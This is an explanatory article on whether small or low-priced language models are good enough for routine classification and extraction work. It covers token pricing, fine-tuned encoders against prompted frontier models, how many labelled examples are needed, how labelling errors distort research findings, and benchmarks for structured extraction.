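# Are small or cheaper language models good enough for routine tasks, and what does that mean for frontier-model demand?

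## What is being compared, and what does "sufficient" mean?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Companies that build these models sell several grades, and a company's most expensive model can cost eighty times as much as its cheapest. Much of the work businesses give them is repetitive. Software sends the same instruction with one document after another, and the next step uses the answers without a person reading each one first. Whether the cheaper models do this work well enough depends partly on how accurate they are and partly on how serious a mistake would be. The answer also matters to the companies that build the most capable models, because they need buyers willing to pay for them.

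A firm that receives a million customer messages a month might use a language model to sort them into billing, delivery, technical faults, cancellations, fraud or "other". Its software appends each message to a fixed instruction that lists the six labels and explains when each applies, sends both to the model, and files the message under the label it returns. This is a routine pipeline, meaning software that applies one narrow instruction to many inputs without a person checking each output first.

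The firm has to choose among models that differ in their number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts and the computer uses to work out every reply. Models with more parameters are usually more capable and need more computing per answer. Here, a small model has fewer than about 15 billion parameters. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models on sale at a given date, whatever its size.

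### What a million messages cost

Sellers bill by the token, a piece of text about three quarters of an English word long. Suppose the instruction takes 350 tokens, the average message 150 and the label 10. The firm then sends 500 million tokens a month and gets 10 million back. Sellers price input and output separately, and output costs more because the computer takes in a prompt in a single pass but has to produce the reply step by step (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*).

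The table gives list prices at the start of December 2026, in dollars per million tokens, and the firm's monthly bill under the assumptions above. The prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. The GPT-6 Luna price is the standard rate from a slightly earlier version of OpenAI's list.

| Maker | Level | Model | Input | Output | Example bill per month |
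|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | $4,400 |
| Anthropic | Mid-priced | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $1,100 |
| Anthropic | Low-priced | Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $55 |
| OpenAI | Frontier | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | $4,400 |
| OpenAI | Mid-priced | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $1,100 |
| OpenAI | Low-priced | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $55 |
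| Google | Frontier | Gemini 4 Carbon | $4.00 | $20.00 | $2,200 |
| Google | Mid-priced | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 | $7.50 | $825 |
| Google | Low-priced | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 | $2.50 | $175 |

Anthropic and OpenAI charge identical prices at all three levels. Google's range is much narrower, with its most expensive model costing about thirteen times as much as its cheapest on this job. Prices also change quickly. Carbon cost half as much until its introductory rate ended on 30 November, and Fable 5.2 is a fifth cheaper than the previous version. Haiku 5.5 costs a tenth of what its year-old predecessor did (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*). A claim that a cheap model is "ten times cheaper" should therefore give the date of the prices it compares.

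List price is also only a rough guide to what a call costs. Many models write reasoning tokens before they answer, and Google's developer price list states that the output rate covers these too. When the answer is a one-word label, reasoning can make up most of the bill. If Haiku 5.5 wrote 200 tokens of reasoning before each label, the firm would pay $155 a month instead of $55. Willison notes that users can turn the model's reasoning down but not off. When he asked it for the same drawing at the lowest and highest effort settings, the highest cost 36 times as much. Models also split text into tokens differently, and a long prompt Willison tried used about 1.25 times as many tokens on the new Haiku as on the old one.

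The price gap between grades also depends on the job. Anthropic charges less for text it has recently processed and stored, such as a long instruction that never changes, and the discount is steeper on Fable. Fable therefore costs eighty times as much as Haiku for fresh text but twenty times as much for stored text. The gap also narrows for very long documents, because Haiku's price rises fivefold once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens. Anthropic puts a typical web page at 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF at 125,000, so Fable would cost sixteen times as much as Haiku in a pipeline that reads whole papers. Batch processing, for work that can wait, halves the price of both models and doesn't change the ratio.

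### Prompting, fine-tuning and encoders

The firm can get its labels by prompting a general model with an instruction in plain English. The prompt can include no worked examples (zero-shot) or a few messages that are already labeled (few-shot). Prompting doesn't change the model, so if the firm opens a seventh desk, it can add the desk by editing a line of the prompt.

Alternatively, the firm can fine-tune an existing model, which means changing its parameters by training it further on examples of this one task, such as two thousand messages that staff have already sorted. This requires labelled examples and engineering time at the start, but afterwards the firm can often send a much shorter instruction or none at all.

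Fine-tuning also makes it practical to use an encoder such as BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018. Once trained, the encoder reads a message and scores each label, and the software picks the label with the highest score. The larger of the original BERT models has about 340 million parameters, few enough to run on an ordinary server without special chips. The encoder can only return labels on its list, but adding a desk requires retraining, and it cannot write a summary. A model that writes text builds its reply one token at a time, so the same model can label messages, extract order numbers and summarise complaints, but it also sometimes answers "Billing, though possibly fraud" when the software expects one word.

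OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users, and its price list offers further training only on two older models that it is retiring. A firm that wants to build its pipeline on a fine-tuned model has good reason to consider models it can download.

### Small, cheap, open-weight and behind the frontier

People describe the alternatives to frontier models as small, cheap, open or a generation old. These are four different properties, but people often conflate them and regularly use evidence about one to support a claim about another.

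None of the three price lists gives a parameter count. *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls Haiku 5.5 its most capable small model, but a buyer has only the company's word that it is small. The buyer can see that it costs much less per call than a frontier model. A good result from Haiku is therefore evidence about what $55 a month buys, but very little evidence about how a model with seven billion parameters would do on the firm's own machine.

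*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as open if its parameters ("weights") are publicly available and as closed if users can reach it only through a restricted service. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi are well-known open-weight families, all from Chinese companies. OpenAI and Google also publish open-weight models, so the label applies to individual models rather than companies.

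An open-weight model can be very large and still cheap. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters, more than forty times the limit for a small model here, but it uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, which reduces the computing needed. Anyone with the hardware can offer the same model, so hosts also undercut one another on price. Demirer and colleagues studied prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to hundreds of models, and found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones of the same measured intelligence. Some had more than twenty competing hosts. The study measured intelligence by scores on general benchmarks, so a cheap open model may not sort this firm's messages as well as a closed one with the same score.

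That discount also applied to 2025, and the cheapest closed models have since become cheaper. Kanchwala reports that Anthropic's move from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 in October 2026 cut the price by 90% for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, which is as large as the whole 2025 discount.

A small model can be expensive to run when volume is low. Suppose the firm downloads a four-billion-parameter model and rents one graphics processor to run it, at an assumed $2 an hour. Keeping the processor on day and night, so that messages never wait, costs about $1,460 a month regardless of how many it handles. That is a third of the bill for Fable 5.2 and more than twenty-six times the bill for Haiku 5.5. On these assumptions, hosting becomes cheaper than Fable at about 330,000 messages a month, but cheaper than Haiku only at about 27 million, or ten a second around the clock, and only if the processor can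 keep up. Nearly all of the firm's hosting bill pays for idle time. If it let messages pile up and rented the processor for a few hours a week, it would pay far less, though someone would still have to maintain the system. The firm could also pay another company to host the model. LM Market Cap, a price-comparison site, lists Google's Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters, at $0.04 for input and $0.08 for output, which brings the month's work to about $21.

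Models fall behind the frontier over time, but age alone does not make them cheap. Anthropic still lists Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. The firm would pay $8,250 a month for it, nearly twice the price of the far more capable Fable 5.2. A given level of ability does get cheaper with time. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the 2023 state of the art had become about a thousand times cheaper by late 2025. Buyers get that saving by moving to newer, often smaller models, and may get none of it if they stay with an old one. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, which is probably why people treat "open" and "behind" as the same thing. But Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, is closed and still well short of the frontier because Anthropic built it to be cheap.

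### What counts as a correct answer

Model developers already recommend cheaper models for routine work. Anthropic describes Haiku 5.5 as a model for classification, extraction and routing, and Google recommends Flash-Lite for translation and simple data processing. On *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its frontier model, Anthropic advises customers to start with the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday work. This is sales advice, not a measurement of accuracy, though a seller has little to gain from recommending a product that will disappoint customers. Measuring accuracy requires knowing what counts as a right answer, which differs from task to task.

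Classification means choosing a label from a fixed list. An output is correct if it matches the label that a competent person would choose under the firm's own rules. Checking is cheap: staff label a few hundred messages by hand and count how often the model agrees. The count has a trap in it when one label is rare. If 1% of messages report fraud, a model that never answers "fraud" is right about fraud 99% of the time and useless for catching it. Researchers therefore often report F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision (the share of the model's "fraud" labels that are right) with recall (the share of real fraud reports that it finds):

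F1 = 100 × 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that finds 80% of the fraud reports and is right in half the cases it flags scores 62, while the model that never flags anything scores 0.

Extraction means pulling stated facts out of a document into named fields, such as the parties, start date and notice period in a contract. A correct output matches the values in the document and leaves a field empty when the document doesn't give one. A person can check each field against the page, and software can do some of the checking automatically, such as confirming that a date is real or that the lines of an invoice add up to its total. Software is much worse at detecting a plausible value in the wrong field, such as the signing date entered as the start date.

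Summarisation has no single correct output, and two good summaries of the same report may share hardly a sentence. A summary must state only what its source supports and include what the reader needs to know. Checking either properly means reading the source, which is the work the summary was meant to save. Mistakes can therefore go unnoticed for a long time, and a firm may believe a cheap model is doing well because nobody has checked.

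### When a cheaper model is sufficient

A cheaper model is sufficient for a job when its extra errors cost the user less than the model saves. The frontier model also makes errors, so only the additional errors the cheaper model makes count as extra. Because the cost of an error depends on the user, the same model with the same error rate may be sufficient for a shop but not for a hospital.

The cheaper model therefore doesn't need to be as accurate. When a delivery question goes to the billing desk, a clerk forwards it and the customer waits a little longer. Moving from Fable 5.2 to Haiku 5.5 would save the firm about $4,300 a month, enough to justify a fair number of forwarded messages.

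Equal accuracy isn't always enough either. Suppose two models each get 95% of the messages right, so that each makes 50,000 mistakes a month. The first mostly confuses billing with delivery, while the second files several thousand fraud reports under "other", where nobody looks until the following week. The firm would be wrong to treat the two models as equals. A model's mistakes might also fall mainly on customers who write in one language, or its score might come from a public test whose tidy sentences look nothing like the messages the firm receives.

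Switching may also not save the firm money. It first has to label a test sample, adjust the instruction and watch the results for a while. At a million messages a month, the savings soon cover the cost of that work. A firm with ten thousand messages a month would spend only $44 a month on Fable 5.2, so even a free model that made no extra mistakes could save it at most $44 a month, which is less than the cost of an afternoon of an engineer's time.

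## Do small models classify text as well as frontier models?

Most of the evidence on classification tasks like the firm's compares a fine-tuned encoder of at most a few hundred million parameters to a much larger, prompted general model. The encoder often does better if it is trained on enough examples, but the number it needs varies greatly between tasks.

### How an encoder becomes a classifier

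Before an encoder learns categories such as billing or fraud, its developers hide words in large amounts of ordinary text and train it to predict them from the words on either side. Bucher and Martini (2024), in *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models*, explain that this training gives sentences with similar meanings similar internal representations, even when the wording differs.

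When a message arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector, which in the base version of BERT is a list of 768 numbers. To make a classifier, an engineer adds one more layer that holds a list of weights for each label. The layer multiplies each number in the vector by the matching weight and adds up the results:

score for label k = w_k · h + b_k

Here h is the message's vector, w_k is the label's list of weights and b_k is a constant. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

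probability of label k = exp(score for k) / sum of exp(score) over all labels

The new weights start out random, so the first answers are useless. For each labelled message in training, the software checks how much probability the model assigned to the right label and shifts the weights slightly to raise it. It adjusts the encoder's parameters in the same step, so the vectors for billing and delivery messages gradually move apart. For six desks, the final layer has only 4,614 parameters. The other 110 million or so had already been trained, so a modest set of examples can be enough.

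A prompted model has no such layer, so the firm's software has to match the model's written answer to a desk. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) note in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* that a failed match produces a wrong label rather than an error. With an encoder, the firm could also send every message with more than a 10% chance of fraud to the fraud desk. That requires usable probabilities, which none of the 19 hosted language models they tested returned.

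### Encoders against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared the accuracy, cost and speed of small fine-tuned models with those of prompted frontier models. The small models were BERT, RoBERTa (a BERT variant) and DistilBERT (a compressed version of BERT). The frontier models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, each prompted with and without worked examples. Valdes Gonzalez fine-tuned each small model three times per dataset with different random seeds and ran each prompt three times.

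IMDB contains whole film reviews labelled positive or negative, and SST-2 contains short phrases and sentences from reviews with the same two labels. AG News has four news topics, and DBPedia has 14 categories such as company, athlete and village. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The table shows the best model on each side, with the cost per million requests at January 2026 prices and the median response time.

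| Dataset | Labelled training examples | Best encoder | F1 | Cost | Time | Best prompted model | F1 | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 25,000 | RoBERTa | 94.84 | $33 | 622 ms | Claude, few-shot | 96.48 | $2,120 | 1,315 ms |
| SST-2 | 47,144 | BERT | 94.42 | $8 | 147 ms | Claude, few-shot | 94.41 | $600 | 1,109 ms |
| AG News | 120,000 | RoBERTa | 94.63 | $10 | 189 ms | Claude, zero-shot | 91.35 | $441 | 1,435 ms |
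| DBPedia | 560,000 | DistilBERT | 99.40 | $7 | 133 ms | Claude, zero-shot | 98.83 | $752 | 1,128 ms |

The encoders scored clearly higher on AG News and slightly higher on DBPedia, where BERT also scored 99.40, and they tied on SST-2. On IMDB they scored 1.6 points lower. At those rates, RoBERTa would misclassify about 52,000 reviews in a million and Claude about 35,000. Whether that difference is worth $2,087 depends on what a misclassified review costs.

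The abstract puts the encoders' advantage at one to two orders of magnitude in both cost and latency. The cost figures support this, since even the cheapest prompted setup cost about 25 times as much as the most expensive encoder on the same data, but most of the latency figures don't. The largest latency gap was about fourteenfold, between Claude and DistilBERT on SST-2. GPT-4o took roughly two to four times as long as the encoders on the three sets of shorter texts. On IMDB, its median was 345 milliseconds, compared with 480 for BERT and 622 for RoBERTa, and 95% of its answers arrived within 546 milliseconds, compared with 1,122 for BERT and 1,467 for RoBERTa. These timings depend on the hardware at least as much as on the type of model. The encoders ran on two ordinary processor cores, and IMDB's film reviews are long, so a graphics processor would probably have reversed the IMDB result.

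Since January, the cost gap between encoders and cheaper language models has almost closed. Valdes Gonzalez argued that moderate price cuts were unlikely to change the conclusion, but prices have fallen by more than that. At the list price of Claude Haiku 5.5, the zero-shot IMDB prompt would cost about $39 per million reviews, against $33 for RoBERTa. Adding 200 tokens of reasoning per review would raise the Haiku cost to about $139. The same prompt on Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about $3,100. Haiku 5.5 didn't exist when Valdes Gonzalez ran the tests, so its accuracy on these reviews is unknown, but low running cost is now a strong reason to choose an encoder only when the alternative is an expensive model.

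The encoder costs also leave out training. Each encoder needed only one pass through the training data, which took between two and 53 minutes on a single data-centre graphics processor. Labelling the data can take much longer. The IMDB reviews needed no hand labelling because the reviewers had given the films star ratings. If a firm had to label 25,000 texts of that length by hand, at a minute each, the work would take one person more than ten weeks.

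Training on so many examples also teaches an encoder labeling conventions that a short prompt leaves out. One AG News article in the study's few-shot prompt is about Apple opening a shop in Japan. The dataset labels it science and technology, though a reader could reasonably choose business. An encoder trained on 120,000 labeled articles learns this convention, but a prompt that gives only the four topic names doesn't convey it. Part of the three-point gap on AG News may therefore reflect these conventions rather than a better understanding of news. The large models may have had an advantage too, if they saw the texts with their answers during training. All four datasets have been public for years, and most of the prompts name the dataset.

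Valdes Gonzalez also ranks the models by a "utility" score that divides F1 by cost and penalizes slowness. DistilBERT comes first on every dataset, but the formula gives accuracy so little weight that on IMDB, a classifier that guessed at random and cost a tenth as much as DistilBERT would outrank every model in the study. The separate figures for F1, cost and speed are much more useful than the ranking.

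### Tests of newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Sonnet 4.5 was a mid-priced model, so the study is weak evidence about frontier models. Earlier work has the same limitation. Bucher and Martini found that fine-tuned encoders beat GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Opus on all four of their tasks, which included classifying the tone of economic news and emotions in German political texts. The lead was largest on the more specialised tasks. Edwards and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *Language Models for Text Classification*, got a similar result across 16 datasets, but most of their "large" models had seven billion parameters or fewer, so they count as small by the definition used here. Mathur, Popuri and colleagues at Walmart (2026), in *Best of Both Worlds*, sorted survey answers into 16 classes and got an F1 of 96 from a RoBERTa-based model against 83 from GPT-3.5. The encoder labelled 10,000 records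 in 12 minutes, while GPT-3.5 took six hours. However, GPT-3.5 was several generations old when the paper appeared in October 2026.

The best check on whether the pattern still holds is a test that Ibrahim and Zaki ran in September 2026. They gave 19 current language models 18 social science tasks, with up to 500 texts per task and no worked examples. They then compared the results with scores that another team had published in 2023 for RoBERTa-large, a fine-tuned encoder with about 350 million parameters, on the same test items. RoBERTa-large beat every newer model on 9 of the 17 tasks for which it had a score. Fable 5.1, the most expensive model in the test, beat RoBERTa-large on only seven.

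The table shows macro-F1 scores and the measured cost of labelling a thousand texts for a selection of tasks. Gemma 4 31B is an open-weight Google model with about 31 billion parameters.

| Task | Random guessing | RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | Fable 5.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Haiku 4.5 | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy in peer support | 33.3 | 71.6 | 29.9 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 25.2 |
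| Emotion | 16.7 | 71.6 | 51.2 | 56.5 | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| Political leaning of articles | 33.3 | 85.1 | 76.8 | 82.6 | 59.3 | 64.6 |
| Misinformation in headlines | 50.0 | 81.6 | 82.3 | 82.1 | 82.0 | 80.4 |
| Change in a word's meaning | 50.0 | 62.3 | 82.2 | 84.9 | 59.8 | 70.5 |
| Stance of tweets | 33.3 | 36.1 | 68.8 | 75.8 | 70.5 | 64.2 |
| Persuasion in conversations | 50.0 | 33.3 | 73.7 | 72.5 | 65.9 | 61.1 |
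| Cost per 1,000 texts | | | $7.90 | $0.86 | $0.44 | $0.06 |

Some of the large models' wins reflect failed training of the encoder more than the large models' ability. On persuasion in conversations, the encoder scored 33.3, the same score a classifier gets by giving one answer every time when two labels are equally common. It barely beat guessing on stance and did no better than guessing on a dialect task. It's fair to count these as losses because a firm's own fine-tuning might fail in the same way, though the firm would notice as soon as it tested the result. Four of the encoder's nine wins were by less than three points, too little to mean much with 500 texts.

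For a buyer without labelled data, the more useful comparison is among the prompted models. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest median score of all 19, at 66.9. Fable 5.1 had a median of 65.3 and cost nine times as much. Haiku 4.5 scored 59.9 at about an eighteenth of Fable's cost, and Gemma scored 61.1 at less than a hundredth. The gaps between models varied by task. In spotting misinformation in headlines, all four models in the table scored within two points of one another, so Fable wasn't worth its higher cost. In judging whether a word had changed its meaning, Fable led Haiku by 22 points. Ibrahim and Zaki ran the OpenAI and Google models at low reasoning effort, so some of those models could probably have done better at a higher price.

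Gemma is cheap but not small. The study's evidence on small models without task-specific training comes from decision models, a newer kind that takes a question and a list of permitted labels and returns a probability for each label. The best open-weight one, SemIf-4B, is an unmodified four-billion-parameter model plus software that reads the probability the model assigns to each label. Its median score of 55.0 was higher than those of four of the 19 language models, though it skipped a few tasks. A model with 0.6 billion parameters scored only 27.8, or 36.1 after general training in answering such questions. RoBERTa-large is smaller still, which suggests that its success depends heavily on labelled examples. The leading commercial decision model, TypeSafe's Jev, scored 58.1 and costs less than three cents per thousand texts. TypeSafe hasn't published Jev's architecture, so this result is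 evidence about cheap models but not necessarily about small ones.

### How many labelled examples a small model needs

In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) investigated how many training examples a fine-tuned model needs to outperform a prompted one. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on between ten examples and a full dataset, repeated each training run 100 times, and compared the results with six general models.

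Their main answer is an average of 100 examples, but the number varies so much between tasks that the average is of little use for planning. In the table, the first number in each pair is how many examples the best encoder needs to overtake the best prompted model on average. The second is how many it needs to stay ahead even after a somewhat unlucky run, with its average minus one standard deviation still above the prompted model's average plus one standard deviation.

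| Dataset | What the model decides | Labels | Examples needed to beat zero-shot | Examples needed to beat few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS | What a user wants from a voice assistant | 7 | 30 / 40 | 50 / never |
| TREC | What kind of question someone is asking | 6 | 30 / 50 | 250 / 600 |
| AG News | News topic | 4 | 40 / 60 | 300 / 800 |
| DBPedia | Type of thing described | 14 | 40 / 40 | 50 / 100 |
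| MRPC | Whether two sentences mean the same | 2 | 350 / 500 | 375 / 700 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2 | 350 / 700 | 500 / never |
| SST-2 | Whether a phrase is positive | 2 | 350 / 900 | 9,000 / 20,000 |
| BoolQ | The answer to a yes-or-no question about a passage | 2 | 4,250 / 6,000 | 5,000 / never |

The tasks with only two labels needed the most examples, probably because of what those tasks require rather than the number of labels. A model can often identify a news topic from a few words, but it has to understand a passage to answer a question about it. The firm's sorting job looks most like SNIPS, so a hundred or so labelled messages might be enough for a first attempt. The firm needs to label a few hundred anyway to test whichever model it chooses, though it can't use the same messages for training and testing.

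Those numbers are probably too low for a comparison with today's frontier models. The general models in the study were GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's budget model, and five open-weight models with at most 13 billion parameters. An encoder may never catch up with a stronger model. On IMDB, none of the encoders that Valdes Gonzalez trained on 25,000 examples matched GPT-4o, even when GPT-4o was given no examples.

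A firm with very few labels could fine-tune a small generative model instead. Pecher and colleagues found that fine-tuned models of up to seven billion parameters did almost as well with ten labelled examples as with the full dataset. On SST-2, an encoder needed 20,000 examples to overtake them. But these generative models cost more to run than an encoder.

### Where large models have the advantage

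The case for a large model is clearest when a firm has no labeled examples and needs an answer this week. Pecher and colleagues recommend prompting for quick prototypes and for tasks without well-defined classes. A firm still debating what counts as a "cancellation" can rewrite one sentence of a prompt and run the messages again, whereas with an encoder it would have to relabel its training examples. If the desks change every month, the encoder may be out of date before it has paid for itself.

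Vague guidelines don't always favour the large model, however. On the empathy task, all 19 language models that Ibrahim and Zaki tested scored below random guessing, while the fine-tuned encoder scored 71.6. The people who labelled those conversations evidently applied a fairly consistent standard, but the prompt didn't convey it. Examples may be the only way to pass on a rule that staff apply consistently but can't write down. If staff disagree about the labels, neither prompting nor fine-tuning will work well until the firm settles the rule.

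Rare labels are harder for an encoder to learn. Edwards and Camacho-Collados say fine-tuning is impractical for crime and fraud detection, where the data are lopsided, and for medical and legal work, where only a few experts can do the labelling. If 1% of the firm's messages report fraud, staff would have to read about 5,000 of them to find 50 examples. A large model can work from a description because it has already learned roughly what fraud looks like.

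The firm could also use the large model just once. Valdes Gonzalez suggests having large models draft the guidelines and produce provisional labels, then training an encoder on the results to do the daily sorting. At the prices given earlier, Fable 5.2 would label 10,000 messages for $44. Staff could then check the few hundred it marked as fraud instead of reading thousands. The encoder would copy any mistakes staff missed, and it would never learn from the fraud reports the large model had overlooked.

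### What labelling errors do to research findings

A misfiled message usually causes a problem only for that message, but when labels feed into a statistic, a small bias in the errors can create a false pattern. Suppose 10% of the messages from both the firm's app and its website are cancellations. A model finds all of them but also wrongly adds the label to 4% of app messages and 1% of website messages. Although the model is right at least 96% of the time on both, the firm's report will show 14% cancellations from the app and 11% from the website. The firm may then start redesigning the app because of a difference created by the model's errors.

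Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this sort of thing misleads social scientists. They had 18 models, none of them fine-tuned for the tasks, produce 13 million labels for 37 tasks from published studies. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis they ran the same regression twice, once with human labels and once with a model's, and checked whether the two agreed on statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Their measure of risk is:

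risk = (false positives + missed effects + reversed effects) / 2

The first term is a share of the hypotheses where the human labels show no effect, and the other two are shares of the hypotheses where the labels do show an effect. The formula therefore averages the error rates for the two groups.

| Model | Parameters | Risk of a wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 42% |
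| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 32% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini | not published | 33% |
| GPT-4o | not published | 31% |
| Random labels | | 53% |

The one-billion-parameter Llama was barely better than random labels, so some small models are too small for this work without fine-tuning. Above about seven billion parameters, extra size made very little difference. The risk was about three percentage points lower with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model than with the 7-billion-parameter one, and GPT-4o was only two points better than its budget version. The study includes no 2026 frontier models, which might do better.

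High accuracy gave only limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, Baumann and colleagues found that some models with an F1 of 93 produced labels that led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Even when a model's labels correctly showed a real effect, the estimated size of that effect was off by 41% to 77% on average, depending on the model. The prompt's wording made little difference overall, but a researcher who wanted a particular answer could look for it by trying different models and prompts. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination produced a statistically significant result.

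The 31% figure sounds worse than it is, partly because a result counts as wrong even if its p-value only moves from 0.04 to 0.06. The human labels are also an imperfect reference, since they come from a limited sample of texts. Error rates were highest near the significance threshold, but errors remained common far from it, so borderline cases explain only part of the problem.

Human labels helped more than a better model did. Using 100 human labels alone gave a false-positive rate of around 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without correcting for the model's errors. But such a small sample misses many real effects. Statistical corrections that combine the two kinds of label also reduced false positives, but raised the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Even 1,000 human labels on their own left an overall risk of error of about 20%.

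## Can small models extract structured information from documents?

Unlike in classification, nobody can list the possible answers to an extraction task in advance. On short documents, small models trained for the task come close to much larger ones and sometimes beat them. They do far worse on long documents, partly because of how developers run them.

### From a clause to a record

Suppose the firm wants the main terms of its supplier contracts in a database, and one contract contains this clause:

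"This Agreement, signed on 3 March 2026 by Harrow Freight Ltd and Delmar Foods plc (the 'Customer'), takes effect on the first day of the following month and runs for two years. The Customer may terminate it on ninety days' written notice."

| Field | Correct value | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| First party | Harrow Freight Ltd | Find the right span of text and copy it |
| Start date | 2026-04-01 | Normalise the wording, here by working out the date and writing it in a standard form |
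| Party that may terminate | Delmar Foods plc | Link "the Customer" to the company it stands for |
| Renewal term | empty | Decide that the contract has none |

A model can be good at one of these and poor at another. An empty field is the hardest to check, because a person can confirm a value by looking at one passage but must read the whole contract to confirm a blank. A wrongly empty field may prompt someone to look up the answer, but an invented renewal term looks like any other entry in the database.

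### Valid format and correct content

Extraction software usually expects the model to answer in JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. The developer supplies a schema, which lists the fields and the type of value each may hold. A program can instantly check that an answer fits the schema, but an answer with the wrong start date would still pass. *Replacing Large Language Models with Jev Decision Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about software that reads service requests, where valid JSON can still name the wrong service.

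Several providers offer constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the schema as the model generates its answer. In principle, this makes every answer fit the schema, but it doesn't help the model extract the correct values, such as the right date.

Even large models have trouble with format when the schema is big. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 35 documents. On sports results, 90% of the answers were valid but only 12.5% of the fields passed. The second figure understates the models' accuracy, because a whole table of athletes counted as one field and could fail even when most of its values were right. On company financial reports, which had a schema of 369 fields, no model produced a valid answer. Constrained decoding lowered the share of valid answers across the whole test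 from 51% to 37%, mostly because the providers' systems rejected complicated schemas.

Very small models can fail to produce the required format even when the task is easy. In *VAREX*, Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 1,777 one-page US government forms. They filled the forms with made-up values so that they knew every right answer. The typical form had 11 fields. The table shows results for selected models reading the forms as images.

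| Model | Parameters | Fields correct | Forms without any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not published | 98.0% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 8 billion | 96.6% | 78.2% |
| GPT-4o | not published | 94.8% | 64.3% |
| NuExtract 2.0 | 2 billion | 90.8% | 52.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 65.3% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2 billion | 34.2% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2-VL | 2 billion | 9.7% | 4.3% |

The two-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL could read the forms well enough, getting 91.5% of the fields right when its answer followed the schema. On other forms, it often found the right values but wrapped them in copied pieces of the schema, so the software couldn't use them. This happened when the schema used a common shorthand that defines something once, such as an address, and then refers back to it. When Barzelay and colleagues replaced those references with the full definitions, accuracy on the affected forms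 rose from 27% to 92%.

Training also fixes the problem. NuExtract 2.0 is Qwen2-VL with extra training in extraction, which raised its score from 9.7% to 90.8% without making the model larger. In *LLMStructBench* (2026), another test of structured extraction, accuracy did not rise consistently with model size, and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model beat several 70-billion-parameter models.

The last column of the table matters most to a firm that won't check the results. If a model gets each field right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance that a record with n fields has no error is:

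chance of a perfect record = pⁿ

If errors were independent, a model with 99% accuracy per field would get all 26 fields in a contract right only 77% of the time. Real errors cluster in difficult documents, so the true figure is usually somewhat higher. Even so, NuExtract 2.0 got nine in ten fields right but made at least one mistake on nearly half the forms.

### Matching text to field names

Encoders can extract text without writing JSON. The encoder classifiers described earlier learn a fixed list of weights for each label, so adding a label requires retraining. GLiNER, a family of small encoders, instead computes the equivalent of those weights from the field's name. According to *GLiNER Guard* (2026), GLiNER scores candidate spans of text against descriptions in ordinary language.

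For the clause above, the software would send the encoder the contract text along with field names such as "company" and "notice period". The encoder produces a vector for each field name and for each run of words up to a set length, and then compares them:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s · f))

Here s is the vector for the span and f is the vector for the field name. The score is near one when the span and field name match, and the software keeps spans that score above a threshold. Training on many kinds of field makes the encoder produce similar vectors for matching names and spans, even when the names weren't in the training data. The firm can therefore add "governing law" by including those words in its next request. A variant of GLiNER encodes the field names separately and stores the vectors, which saves computation when a long list of fields rarely changes.

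*GLiNER2* (2025) describes a version with 205 million parameters that also accepts a longer description of each field, chooses labels and groups values into nested records, all in one pass. The encoder copies values from the document, so it can't return a company that the contract doesn't mention. It also can't convert "the first day of the following month" to 1 April, so the firm would need other software for that step. It may still return the signing date instead of the start date. The firm can add a field without retraining the encoder, but should still test how well the encoder finds it.

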